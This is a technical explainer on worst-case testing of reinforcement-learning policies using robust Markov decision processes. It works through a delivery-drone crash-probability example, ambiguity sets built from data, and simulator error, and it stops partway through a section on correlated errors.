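# Testing Learned Policies Against Worst-Case Transition Models Before Deployment

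## The question a worst-case test asks

A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on a system's current state or its whole history so far. Engineers now often use reinforcement learning to produce policies. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy towards those that earned more reward. The resulting policy fits the simulator or data used to train it, and it may do badly in deployment if the world responds differently to the same actions. Worst-case testing tries to measure this risk before deployment. The tester specifies a set of plausible models of how the world responds and computes how badly the policy can do in any of them. The mathematics comes from the theory of robust Markov decision processes, which operations researchers began developing in the 1970s and which researchers in AI and formal verification now also work on.

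### A policy inside a model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step the system is in some state, the policy picks an action, and the system moves at random to a next state and earns a reward. The transition model, also called the kernel and written P, gives the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

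The policy, written π, may be simpler or more complicated than the process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) orders policies by how much information they may use. The simplest kind always takes the same action in the same state. A more general kind may pick at random among actions, and the most general may use every state and action since the start. A neural network with internal memory belongs to the last class.

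Performance usually means the expected discounted return,

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The notation R(π, P) makes plain that a policy has no performance of its own, only a performance in a given model.

Safety requirements more often concern an event than a sum of rewards. The natural measure is then the failure probability, which is the chance that the system ever reaches a bad state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that computing it takes only a small change to the method used for rewards. They drop the rewards, give the target states (here, the bad states) the value 1, and give every other state the average value of its successors. They also point out that fixing the policy removes all the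 choices from the process and leaves a Markov chain, which moves between states at random. Evaluating one policy is therefore easier than finding the best one.

The running example is a delivery drone under a fixed policy. It has two working states, Cruise and Degraded (for example, with a failing sensor or an icing rotor), and each trip ends in delivery or a crash.

| From | Delivered | Cruise | Degraded | Crashed |
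|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.90 | – | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Degraded | – | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |

These numbers already include the effects of the policy's choices. The 0.10 in the second row depends on both the physics of a damaged drone and how the policy responds to the damage.

Let x be the probability that a trip ends in a crash when the drone is in Cruise, and y the same probability from Degraded. Each equals the chance of crashing at once plus the chance of crashing later:

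x = 0.01 + 0.09y

y = 0.10 + 0.90x

Substituting the second line into the first gives x = 0.019 + 0.081x, so x = 0.019/0.919, or 2.07%. The figure from Degraded is 11.9%. Suppose the operator requires that no more than 5% of trips from Cruise end in a crash. The drone easily meets that requirement on these numbers.

### Chance and ignorance

The 2.07% depends on estimated probabilities, which leaves two kinds of not-knowing. Even someone who has every number in the table exactly right can't know whether tomorrow's flight will crash, because that is a matter of chance. The tester also doesn't know whether the numbers are right. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, follows the decision analysts' convention of calling the first kind "uncertainty" and the second "ambiguity". The set of transition models that a tester treats as plausible is therefore called the ambiguity set, although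 many papers call it the "uncertainty set". The nominal model is the single best estimate, which here is the table above.

Over many flights, chance averages out, but a mistake in the model does not, because it shifts the crash risk of every trip in the same direction. In 1,000 independent trips under the nominal model, the operator should expect about 21 crashes, and more than 35 would be very surprising. If the drone in fact enters Degraded twice as often as the table lists, and Degraded is in fact twice as dangerous, the expected number rises to about 54. Simulating another million flights under the nominal model would not reveal this mistake, only estimate the 2.07% crash probability more precisely.

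There is reason to expect this problem in optimised policies. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the observation that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are far from accurate in many practical problems. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, add a selection effect known as the optimizer's curse. Training favours the policy that looks best in the estimated model, and that policy looks best partly because the estimate errs in its favour. On average, the chosen policy will therefore perform worse than the model predicts, and in a sequential problem the same wrong belief causes harm at every stage. Re-evaluating the policy in the model used to train it does not remove the error.

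One response is to put a probability on each candidate model and average over the models. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the conference version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui object that this Bayesian approach needs a complete prior distribution over transition matrices, which practitioners seldom have. The objection is strong when the tester would have to invent the prior. A tester who has a defensible distribution over environments should use it, and one of the kinds of claim described below relies on such a distribution.

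### Evaluating a policy and planning one

Write 𝒫 for the ambiguity set. Robust evaluation means computing, for one fixed policy π,

inf over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The infimum, "inf", is the largest number that the return never falls below under any model in the set. Grand-Clément proves that some model in the set attains the infimum whenever the set is compact, so for practical purposes it is a minimum. With finitely many states and actions, compact means that the set includes its own boundary. The tester can then ask for a worst-case model as well as the number, though there may be several such models. If the measure is a failure probability, larger is worse, so the infimum is replaced by the supremum, "sup", which is the smallest number that the probability never exceeds under any model in the set.

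A set of four models is enough to see the computation at work. Let d be the probability of going from Cruise to Degraded, with any increase taken from delivery, and q the probability of crashing from Degraded. The two equations then give

x = (0.01 + dq) / (1 − d(1 − q)).

Suppose the tester considers it plausible that either number, or both, is double the estimate.

| d | q | Crash probability from Cruise |
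|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.07% |
| 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.02% |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 3.34% |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 5.37% |

The worst case is 5.37%, so the drone fails its requirement. With either error alone, it would have met the requirement comfortably, so a tester who varied one parameter at a time, as sensitivity analyses commonly do, would have passed it. The two errors multiply, giving the product dq, because the drone has to degrade before the danger of being degraded can matter. Grand-Clément notes that returns generally contain products of transition probabilities, that these products are of higher order the longer the process runs, and that finding the worst case is therefore not an ordinary convex optimisation problem. A tester can try every model in a set of four, but realistic sets contain infinitely many. For some of these sets, even evaluating a single policy is NP-hard, which in practice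 means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Robust planning puts a second optimisation outside the first:

sup over π of inf over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Robust optimization looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance. Papers often describe this problem as a game. In Iyengar's version, the decision maker chooses a policy, and an adversary observes it and then chooses the transition probabilities that make that policy perform worst. The adversary is a way to keep track of the order of the two choices, so the game makes sense even if nothing in the environment is hostile.

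Most of the literature is about planning, but someone validating an existing policy, perhaps one trained by another company, needs evaluation. They need to know whether that policy meets the 5% limit, and finding a different policy with a better worst case does not tell them.

Planning is still useful for explaining a failed test, because no policy can have a better worst case over the set than the planning optimum. If the best attainable worst case for the drone were 5.2%, no retrained policy could meet the limit, and the operator would have to gather data that rules out some of the models, improve the hardware, or revisit the limit. If it were 3%, the failure would be due to the policy.

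The benchmark has to cover the same kind of policy as the one being tested. Grand-Clément gives a small example. From a start state, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the decision maker does not know which. The best memoryless policy can only toss a coin on every visit to the start state. A policy with memory tosses the coin once and learns from the result which action is correct. With a discount factor of 0.9, the memoryless policy guarantees a return of 2.37 and the policy with memory guarantees 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. A learned policy that adapts as it goes could therefore beat a "robust optimum" computed over memoryless policies.

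### Why single decisions do not settle the matter

Much existing work on verifying learned policies checks one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. The tester specifies a region of inputs around some state, to allow for sensor noise, and an output that would be unsafe there. A solver then searches the region for an input that produces the unsafe output, or bounds the network's outputs across the region. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the goal is to prove that no bounded error in its lidar readings makes it choose "forward".

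Step-wise checks need no model of the environment, which helps explain why they scale better than the alternatives and have the most mature tools. Only three of the methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate in their survey analyze more than one step. But the lack of a model also limits what step-wise checks can establish, because a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, and small errors can compound. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is locally robust at every step may still violate safety over a long horizon.

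Applying the 5% limit to each step can reject a drone that meets the limit over the whole trip, or pass one that exceeds it. Degraded fails the per-step test because it has a 10% chance of an immediate crash, although only 2.07% of whole trips end badly. Suppose a slower drone delivers with probability 0.10 at each step, keeps cruising with probability 0.89 and crashes with probability 0.01. It passes at every step, but its trip ends in a crash with probability 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%, because it runs the small risk many times.

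Multi-step verification covers whole trajectories, but it requires more computation because the number of situations to track grows quickly with the horizon. It also needs a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues observe that most methods treat the dynamics as known or accurately approximated, an assumption that does not hold for real systems. They leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy and its environment together, or to a set of environments. Robust evaluation provides a guarantee for a set of environments. Step-wise checks are still needed, because the drone's table relies on the assumption that the policy does what the tester expects in each state, and the step-wise tools test whether sensor noise can change that behavior.

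### What a result can claim

The strongest claim a worst-case test can support is a bound that holds for every model in the set, such as "in all of these models, at most 5% of trips end in a crash." The bound covers even the worst combinations of errors that the set allows, but it doesn't cover models outside the set.

Such a bound can carry a statistical guarantee. Suppose the tester builds the set from flight data by a procedure that captures the true transition model at least 95% of the time. Whenever the true model is in the set, the policy's real performance cannot be worse than its worst case over the set, so the bound holds for the real drone with at least 95% confidence. Grand-Clément sets a version of this argument as an exercise. The argument applies to all policies at once, so it still holds if the same data was used to train the policy. The bound may hold more than 95% of the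 time, because a policy can still meet it when the true model is outside the set. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure captures the true model, not the share of places in which the drone is safe.

A different kind of claim concerns the share of environments in which a policy falls short. The tester treats environments, such as delivery districts with their own winds and buildings, as draws from a distribution and bounds the violation risk, which is the probability that the policy performs below the guaranteed level in a newly drawn environment. A typical statement would be that, with 99% confidence, no more than one district in twenty has a crash probability above 5%. The scenario approach derives statements of this form from a sample of environments. The statement contains three probabilities (the confidence level, the share of districts and the crash probability), and reports that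 confuse them are hard to interpret. Unlike a bound over every plausible model, this claim allows for some bad districts. It also doesn't require the tester to decide which models are plausible, provided that future districts come from the same distribution as the sample.

The third possible outcome is that the test finds a failure. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which seeks a proof that a system meets its specification, from falsification, which seeks an input under which it does not. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none proves little, because it may have missed a failure.

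Because the requirement is probabilistic, a failure is a plausible model in which the crash probability exceeds 5%, like the one in the last row of the table above. A single crash in a simulated flight is not a failure, because the drone crashes in about 2% of flights even in the nominal model, and the requirement permits that. The model in the last row alone disproves the claim that the drone is safe in every model of the set. The claim about districts would still hold if such conditions occurred in only one district in a hundred.

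### Where the method comes from

Satia and Lave posed the problem in 1973. They and several successors confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Iyengar complained that this early work did not discuss how to construct the polytope, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times the effort of solving the ordinary one.

Interval models made the idea easier to use. In *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) gave each transition probability a lower and an upper bound, and intended the model for cases where no prior probabilities are available. Their algorithm, interval policy evaluation, computes the tightest range that contains a given policy's value in every model within the bounds. This is nearly the present form of robust evaluation, and it gives the best case as well as the worst. For the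 four drone models, the range would be 2.07% to 5.37%, and its width shows how much the tester's ignorance of the true model affects the result. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) later extended interval models to the probability of reaching a given set of states, which is the type of problem in the drone example.

Two lines of work developed robust dynamic programming in the early 2000s. In one, Nilim and El Ghaoui thought that intervals represented statistical error poorly and could lead to very conservative policies, so they replaced them with sets based on likelihood and entropy. They showed that for such sets, the usual step-by-step recursion for solving an MDP needs only a small modification and adds almost no computation. The conference version of their paper includes a separate recursion for the worst case of a given policy, which is what a tester needs. In a path-planning example, their robust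 policy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal policy, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

Iyengar independently reached similar algorithms and acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had the computational results first. But he argued that they had not shown that the recursion gives the true worst-case value. He said it does so only if the set is rectangular, meaning that an error in one state-action pair places no limit on the errors in others. This is a substantive assumption about the world, and Iyengar warned that it is not always appropriate.

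Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) supplied much of the general theory. Suilen and colleagues credit them with identifying which sets allow a policy to be evaluated in polynomial time and which make the problem NP-hard. Wiesemann and colleagues also use an observed history of the process to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then find the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. The policy performs at least that well with confidence of at least 1 − β, so the guarantee depends on how well the region was built.

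## Building the set of plausible models from data

Each row of the drone's table is a probability distribution over what happens next. Testers usually build the ambiguity set row by row, surrounding each nominal row with other distributions that the data do not rule out. The set needs to be large enough to include the true transition model, but making it too large can cause a safe policy to fail the test.

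### From counts to a set

The data are recorded transitions, each giving a state, the action taken there and the next state. For each pair of state and action, the tester counts the visits, n, and how many of them led to each next state. The nominal probability of each next state is its count divided by n. If the drone crashed at once on 69 of 6,850 visits to Cruise, the nominal crash probability there is 1%. The tester then chooses a shape for the set around each nominal row, and a radius large enough for the set to contain the true row with high probability.

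Each row's set could miss the true probabilities, so the tester has to divide the allowed error among the rows. By the union bound, the chance that at least one set misses is no more than the sum of the chances for each set. For 95% confidence in the whole drone model, splitting the allowed error of 0.05 equally gives each of the two rows 0.025. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) divide the error over every pair of state and action, because they are searching for a policy and don't know in advance which actions it will take. A tester with a fixed policy needs only the pairs that the policy uses.

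The counts are evidence about the true row only if each recorded next state is an independent draw from it. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) justify this assumption by the Markov property and treat every transition as an independent experiment. The assumption fails if the state omits something that persists. For example, if ice stays on the rotor for several steps and the state does not record it, crashes cluster, and 6,850 visits carry less information than the formulas below assume.

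### What each shape allows

Here p̂ is the nominal row and p is a candidate row. The simplest shape is the interval set, which contains every p whose entries lie within their limits and sum to 1. Most other shapes are balls, which contain all distributions within some distance of p̂. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that balls became popular because they can shrink as data accumulate. Earlier sets often fixed only a distribution's mean and variance, which very different distributions can share, including some that ample data would rule out. Ramani and Ghate (2022), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes with Data-Driven, Distance-Based Ambiguity Sets*, proved that if the radii shrink to zero as the data grow, the best worst-case value converges to the best value in the true process.

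The shapes use different distance measures, so an error that is small under one can be large under another. Only some of them allow a candidate row to give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the nominal row.

| Shape | Condition on p (sums run over next states) | Can add an outcome? | Can remove an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | lower limit ≤ p ≤ upper limit | If its upper limit is above 0 | If its lower limit is 0 |
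| Total variation | Σ max(p − p̂, 0) ≤ r | Yes | Yes |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ p log(p/p̂) ≤ r | No | Yes |
| Burg entropy | Σ p̂ log(p̂/p) ≤ r | Yes | No |
| Chi-square, divided by p̂ | Σ (p − p̂)²/p̂ ≤ r | No | Yes |
| Chi-square, divided by p | Σ (p − p̂)²/p ≤ r | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein | least cost of turning p̂ into p ≤ r | Yes | Yes |

Removing an outcome entirely also requires a large enough radius. The two chi-square rows are easy to confuse because papers use the same name for both, but they treat missing outcomes in opposite ways.

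Total variation is the easiest distance to interpret, because its radius is the amount of probability that may move. With a radius of 0.02, the adversary may take 0.02 from delivery and add it to any other outcome. The L1 distance, Σ|p − p̂|, counts both the loss and the gain, so it is twice as large. Under either measure, raising the probability of a crash from 1% to 3% uses as much of the radius as raising the probability of delivery from 90% to 92%, although the first change makes a crash three times as likely.

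Kullback–Leibler and chi-square distances measure each change relative to the size of the entry, so small entries can move only a little in absolute terms, as they do under sampling error. Ou and Bi describe a cruder set of this kind, due to Osogami, in which no probability may exceed 1/α times its estimate. With α = ½, every entry can at most double, so the set contains all four drone models tried earlier.

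To use the Wasserstein distance, the tester must specify how far apart the outcomes are. Each shift of probability is then measured as the amount moved times the distance it moves. This suits physical positions, where a model is more likely to misplace the drone by one metre than by fifty. It can be a poor choice for failures. If the tester sets Crashed at distance 10 from Delivered, a radius of 0.02 lets at most 0.002 of probability move from delivery to a crash. If all outcomes are at distance 1 from one another, the Wasserstein ball is the same as the total variation ball.

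A set's ability to add outcomes matters most for failures that the data do not contain. Suppose the drone had a third state, Returning, with 200 recorded visits and no crashes. A true crash probability of 1.5% would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. Yet every model in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the nominal row gives a crash from Returning zero probability, however large the radius. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) criticizes such sets for this and notes that they can exclude the true distribution while including pathological ones. By contrast, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give every outcome some probability, as long as all distances are finite.

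Some φ-divergences can give probability to outcomes outside the nominal support, though Ou and Bi list confinement to that support as a limitation of the whole family, which includes every shape in the table except intervals and Wasserstein. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a classification of divergences by whether they can "pop" an outcome into the distribution or "suppress" one already there, and total variation can do both. Burg entropy can also pop outcomes, but Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, point out that the amount of probability it can move depends only on the radius and not on how extreme the new outcome is. This is a drawback when extreme outcomes are implausible, but it may be what the tester wants in a safety test.

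*Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) recommends allowing new outcomes when expert opinion or domain knowledge suggests plausible ones that the data lack, and disallowing the removal of observed outcomes when the data are abundant and of high quality. In the drone example, a returning drone can crash, so the set should allow crashes even if the data contain none, and it should keep any that did occur. All these methods can add only outcomes that the tester has listed as states of the model. Handling unlisted events is a separate and harder problem.

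### How much data a radius needs

For L1 balls, Petrik and Russell give a simple proof of a known bound. If a row has m possible outcomes and the tester has seen n visits, then

Pr( Σ|p̂ − p*| ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^m − 2) exp(−nε²/2),

where p* is the true row. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of outcomes, such as "Degraded or Crashed". There are 2^m − 2 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all outcomes, for which no error is possible. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives each group at most an exp(−nε²/2) chance of an error above ε/2. Adding up the groups gives the bound.

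Take m = 3 outcomes, an error probability of 0.025 per state and a radius of 0.02, so that ε = 0.04. Setting 6 exp(−nε²/2) equal to 0.025 gives

n = 2 ln(240)/0.04² ≈ 6,850 visits to each state.

The table lists only two outcomes for Degraded. If the tester is sure that no third outcome is possible, about 5,480 visits are enough. Halving the radius takes four times as much data.

Under the nominal model, the drone enters Degraded about once in ten trips, so collecting 6,850 visits from real flights would take about 70,000 trips and include about 1,450 crashes. No operator will collect that much flight data, so in practice most visits to dangerous states come from a simulator, which can start the drone in Degraded as often as the tester likes.

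Models with many outcomes need even more visits, about 870,000 per row for 1,000 possible next states with the same radius and error. The visits needed per row grow in proportion to the number of outcomes, and models with more states also have more rows, so Petrik and Russell conclude that the dataset has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states. In their experiments, they reduce the data needed by treating any transition absent from the data as impossible. That makes sense for estimating typical returns, but in a safety test it would again rule out the crash from Returning.

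The bound is also looser than it needs to be for the entry that matters most, the crash probability from Cruise. After 6,850 visits, the L1 ball still allows any value from 0 to 3%. But the number of crashes in those visits is a binomial count, so an estimate of 1% has a standard error of only 0.12 percentage points, and a confidence interval for that entry alone is about 1% ± 0.3 points. Getting an equally tight range from the L1 ball would take about 304,000 visits. The ball is this loose because it allows the same error in every entry, and that error has to be large enough to cover entries near 50%, where sampling error is greatest.

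Distances that scale with the entry do better. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the usual radius for a smooth φ-divergence,

r = φ″(1)/(2n) × χ²,

where φ is the function that defines the divergence, φ″(1) is its second derivative at 1, and χ² is the 1 − α quantile, for an allowed error probability α, of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For Kullback–Leibler φ″(1) is 1, so the same 6,850 visits and error of 0.025 give a radius of 0.00054, and the crash entry can rise to 1.34% instead of 3%. The formula is asymptotic, however. It becomes accurate as n grows and carries no guarantee for a particular sample size, whereas the L1 bound holds for every n. It is least reliable where counts are small, which is often where the failures are. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) instead builds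 sets specifically for rare events, with a divergence based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of them.

### Intervals, shared parameters and unvisited states

Intervals let the tester treat each entry according to its own count. Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which is much tighter than one based on Hoeffding's inequality because it exploits the binomial form of the count. Its limits are

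lower = (2np̂ + z² − 1 − z√A) / (2n + 2z²), with A = z² − 1/n + 4np̂(1 − p̂) + 4p̂ − 2,

upper = (2np̂ + z² + 1 + z√B) / (2n + 2z²), with B = z² − 1/n + 4np̂(1 − p̂) − 4p̂ + 2.

z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the error allowed for that entry. The drone has five unknown transitions, three from Cruise and two from Degraded, so an overall error of 0.05 allows 0.01 for each, which gives z = 2.58. For a crash probability of 1% estimated from 6,850 visits, the interval runs from 0.73% to 1.37%. It extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should for a small probability. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, so a tester who needs a strict guarantee from few observations should use an exact binomial interval.

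Dividing the error over many transitions widens the intervals less than one might expect. In one benchmark, a drone model with 86,912 transitions, Schnitzer and colleagues allow a total error of only 0.0001. Even if every transition were unknown, z would rise only to about 6.1, making the intervals a little over twice as wide as with the drone's z of 2.58. With up to a million simulated flights in each environment, the guaranteed probability of completing the task was 0.7100, compared with a true worst value of 0.7110 among the test environments.

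Knowledge of the system's structure can replace some of the data. If physics fixes a transition probability exactly, the tester can enter it as a single number, which also leaves more of the error allowance for the other probabilities. If several transitions depend on the same parameter, Schnitzer and colleagues pool their counts. Suppose a drone's map has 50 cells, each visited 137 times, and the chance of icing is the same in all of them. Pooling gives 6,850 observations of one probability and an interval about seven times narrower than a single cell's. But if icing is concentrated in three cells near a lake, the pooled interval will be narrow and wrong for those three. Pooling also doesn't force the cells to share one value, so the adversary may still pick a different icing rate in each cell unless the tester separately requires the rates to be equal.

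A state-action pair with no visits has no estimate. Schnitzer and colleagues give each outcome known to be possible for that pair a probability interval from μ to 1, where μ is a tiny positive number. In the worst case, the pair then leads almost certainly to the worst of those outcomes. If the drone's records contained no visits to Degraded, the tester would have to treat entering it as a crash, and the crash probability from Cruise would be at least 0.01 + 0.09, or 10%. This result would reflect the missing data as well as the policy. The tester can collect visits to Degraded, pool them with visits to a similar state, or ask engineers for a defensible upper limit. Unvisited states that the policy cannot reach under any model in the set do not affect the result.

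### Sets that need not contain the truth

All the constructions so far aim to contain the true row, but Petrik and Russell showed that a valid bound requires less. Let v̂ be the list of worst-case crash probabilities that the test computes, one for each state. The bound holds if, for every state, the set contains some row p with

Σ p(s′)v̂(s′) ≥ Σ p*(s′)v̂(s′).

The set must contain a row at least as dangerous as the true one, with the danger of each next state measured by v̂. This is enough to ensure that v̂ is never below the true crash probability v. At any state, the difference v̂ − v is at least its average value one step later under the true model. The difference is zero at the end of the trip, where v̂ and v are both 1 for a crash and 0 for a delivery, so it cannot be negative at any earlier state. Petrik and Russell prove the result for discounted returns, where the inequalities are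 reversed, and the same steps work for crash probabilities if every trip eventually ends.

A confidence region satisfies this condition for every possible v̂ and every policy at once, but someone testing one policy needs it for only one v̂, so only one weighted average per row matters. If the tester knew v̂ before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 4,610 visits per state instead of 6,850.

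The difficulty is that v̂ depends on the set, which depends on the data. Petrik and Russell avoid this problem with Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior distribution over transition models and update it with the data to get a posterior. Given the data, v̂ is a fixed list, and only the true model remains uncertain.

Petrik and Russell propose two constructions. The simpler one still produces a region meant to contain the true row. It draws many rows from the posterior, centres an L1 ball on their mean, and makes the ball just large enough to hold the required share of them. The second, called RSVF, starts with a guess at v̂. For each row, it finds the level of danger that the true row exceeds with only the allowed error probability, and builds a small ball that reaches that level. It then recomputes v̂. If the ball is not sufficient for the new v̂, RSVF adds that v̂ to those the ball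 must cover and repeats. If the loop does not end, the tester can use the first construction for the rows that still fail. Petrik and Russell optimise the policy inside the loop, but a tester can hold it fixed.

Both methods need enough posterior draws to estimate an extreme quantile. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 per row. If a model has 50 rows and an overall error of 0.05, each row's limit is the one-in-a-thousand quantile, which 1,000 draws cannot estimate well.

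Some of the advantage comes from dropping the general inequality rather than from the prior. Suppose the records contain 100 visits to Degraded, 10 of which ended in an immediate crash. With two outcomes and an error probability of 0.025, the L1 bound allows a crash probability of up to 24.8%. The posterior from a uniform prior gives a limit of about 17.5%. An exact binomial limit is 17.6%, so a tester could get almost all of the gain here without a prior.

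The measured gains are larger in full problems. In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) tested an earlier version of RSVF on an invasive-species model, in which a land manager decides when to apply control measures. RSVF's guaranteed return had a smaller error than the simpler Bayesian set's, by almost a factor of two, and no guarantee failed. In Petrik and Russell's one-step experiment, with 95% confidence and 200 simulated datasets, RSVF's guarantees failed about 5% of the time, as intended, while the confidence regions' guarantees never failed and so were looser than necessary. In the multi-step problems, even RSVF's guarantees never failed. Russel and Petrik attribute this remaining caution to the union bound, the approximations in building the sets and the assumption that rows err independently.

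The one-step tests in these experiments favour the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true models from the same prior that the methods used, so the prior was right by construction. A tester whose prior makes crashes too unlikely will get a tight bound that can be wrong, and the stated confidence will not reflect the error.

A related approach keeps the confidence region but changes its shape. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, replace the L1 distance with Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, where a larger weight wᵢ makes it more expensive to change entry i. They set the weights from a rough estimate z of the value of each next state:

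wᵢ = |zᵢ − λ| / √(Σ (zⱼ − λ)²), with λ halfway between the largest and smallest z.

Entries with extreme values, which could do the most damage, thus become the hardest to change. The weights also change the sampling bound, so the tester has to recompute the radius. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem where an agent swims against a current, the guaranteed return at 95% confidence rose from 2,278 to 21,591 with a Bayesian set, but only from 490 to 655 with the L1 ball based on Hoeffding's inequality. In an inventory problem, the Bayesian figure rose from 295 to 419. The tables compare the sizes of the guarantees but do not show how often they failed. The sampling theorems also assume the weights are fixed, so a tester without a Bayesian model should choose them before looking at the counts, or from separate data.

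These weights would change little for the drone. From Cruise, the next states have crash probabilities of 0, 0.119 and 1, which give fairly similar weights of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.62. Their result on sparse values is more useful for safety tests. When nearly all outcomes are equally good and one is very bad, a set that limits each entry separately tends to beat an L1 ball. Failure probabilities usually have this form, which is another reason to prefer intervals for them.

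### Sampling error and simulator error

Every radius above measures only how far an estimate may differ from the process that produced the data. Petrik and Russell explicitly require each recorded next state to come from the true transition probabilities. Russel and colleagues say that the errors they treat come from small samples. If the records come from a simulator, the "true" transition probabilities in these theorems are the simulator's.

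Suppose a tester simulates 10 million visits to each drone state, which gives an L1 radius of about 0.0005. If the simulator's icing model halves the true crash probability of 0.20 in the Degraded state, the true row lies nearly 200 times the radius from the estimated row. The tester would report 95% confidence in a set that almost certainly excludes the drone's true transition probabilities. Flight records can be biased in the same way, for instance if the operator flew only in good weather.

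The radius therefore needs a second part for simulator error. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the simulator to the truth is at most the distance from the simulator to the flight data plus the distance from the flight data to the truth. The tester can measure the first distance and bound the second. Kullback–Leibler distances do not obey this inequality, so adding two such radii does not give a valid one. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances*, treat a different error similarly. They first widen the transition probabilities to cover the error from dividing a continuous space into regions, then widen them again for sampling error in the disturbances, such as gusts. Because all their transitions depend on one disturbance distribution, they need only one confidence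 statement, however many regions the model has.

Where real flight data exist, a ball around the simulator gives the same worst case as a ball around the flight data alone. Suppose the simulator gives a 10% crash probability from Degraded, and 400 real visits include 52 crashes, or 13%. The measured gap is 0.03 and the L1 allowance for 400 visits with two outcomes is 0.074, so the radius around the simulator is 0.104 and the crash probability may be as high as 20.4%. A ball around the flight data has the same upper limit, 13% plus 7.4 percentage points.

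The simulator is useful mainly in states with few or no real visits, but the radius for those states has to rest on an assumption. One option is to measure the gap between the simulator and real flight data in well-flown states, then use the largest gap as the radius elsewhere. This assumes the simulator is no worse in the unvisited states, which is doubtful for states like Degraded. Operators avoid such states, so they have few records with which to correct the simulator.

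Engineers can instead vary the simulator's physical parameters, such as wind, payload and rotor thrust, over the ranges they consider credible, and put all the resulting rows in the set. Schnitzer and colleagues combine environments in a similar way when training a policy, keeping the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each transition. The tester can also keep the simulated rows as a finite list for each state. Grand-Clément notes that, if errors in different states are independent, adding weighted averages of the candidate rows does not change the worst case of a fixed policy. Varying the parameters accounts for errors in their values but not for physics missing from the simulator, such as ice.

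For missing physics, engineers can interpret the radius using Peter Huber's contamination model from robust statistics. Kuhn and colleagues describe this model, which mixes a distribution with an arbitrary second one. Applied to a simulator, it means that at each step the simulator's row is right with probability 1 − η, and with probability η any outcome on the list may happen. All such rows lie within a total variation radius of η. With η = 0.02, the crash probability from Cruise can reach 2.98%. An engineer can then judge whether something outside the simulator's physics is likely to affect more than one step in fifty. If no one can defend a value for η, the tester can instead find the largest radius at which the policy still passes, which is the policy's margin.

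## Deciding which errors can occur together

Building an ambiguity set row by row determines how wrong each row can be, but not whether all the rows can be wrong at once. Of the four models tried earlier, the drone failed only in the one that doubled both its chance of degrading and its chance of crashing once degraded. If nothing can cause both errors together, the 5.37% crash probability in that model is a false alarm. The tester therefore has to decide which combinations of errors are plausible, and this decision also affects how hard the worst case is to compute.

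### One wind, two states

Suppose that wind is behind both errors. In still air, freezing fog forms and the drone ices up twice as often as in the nominal model. Gusts clear the fog but make a damaged drone twice as likely to crash. Let g be the strength of the wind, from 0 for still air to 1 for strong gusts. As before, d is the probability of going from Cruise to Degraded and q the probability of crashing from Degraded:

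d = 0.18 − 0.09g

q = 0.10 + 0.10g

| Wind | d | q | Crash probability from Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air (g = 0) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 3.34% |
| Light wind (g = 0.32) | 0.151 | 0.132 | 3.45% |
| Strong gusts (g = 1) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.02% |
| Still air in Cruise, strong gusts in Degraded | 0.18 | 0.20 | 5.37% |

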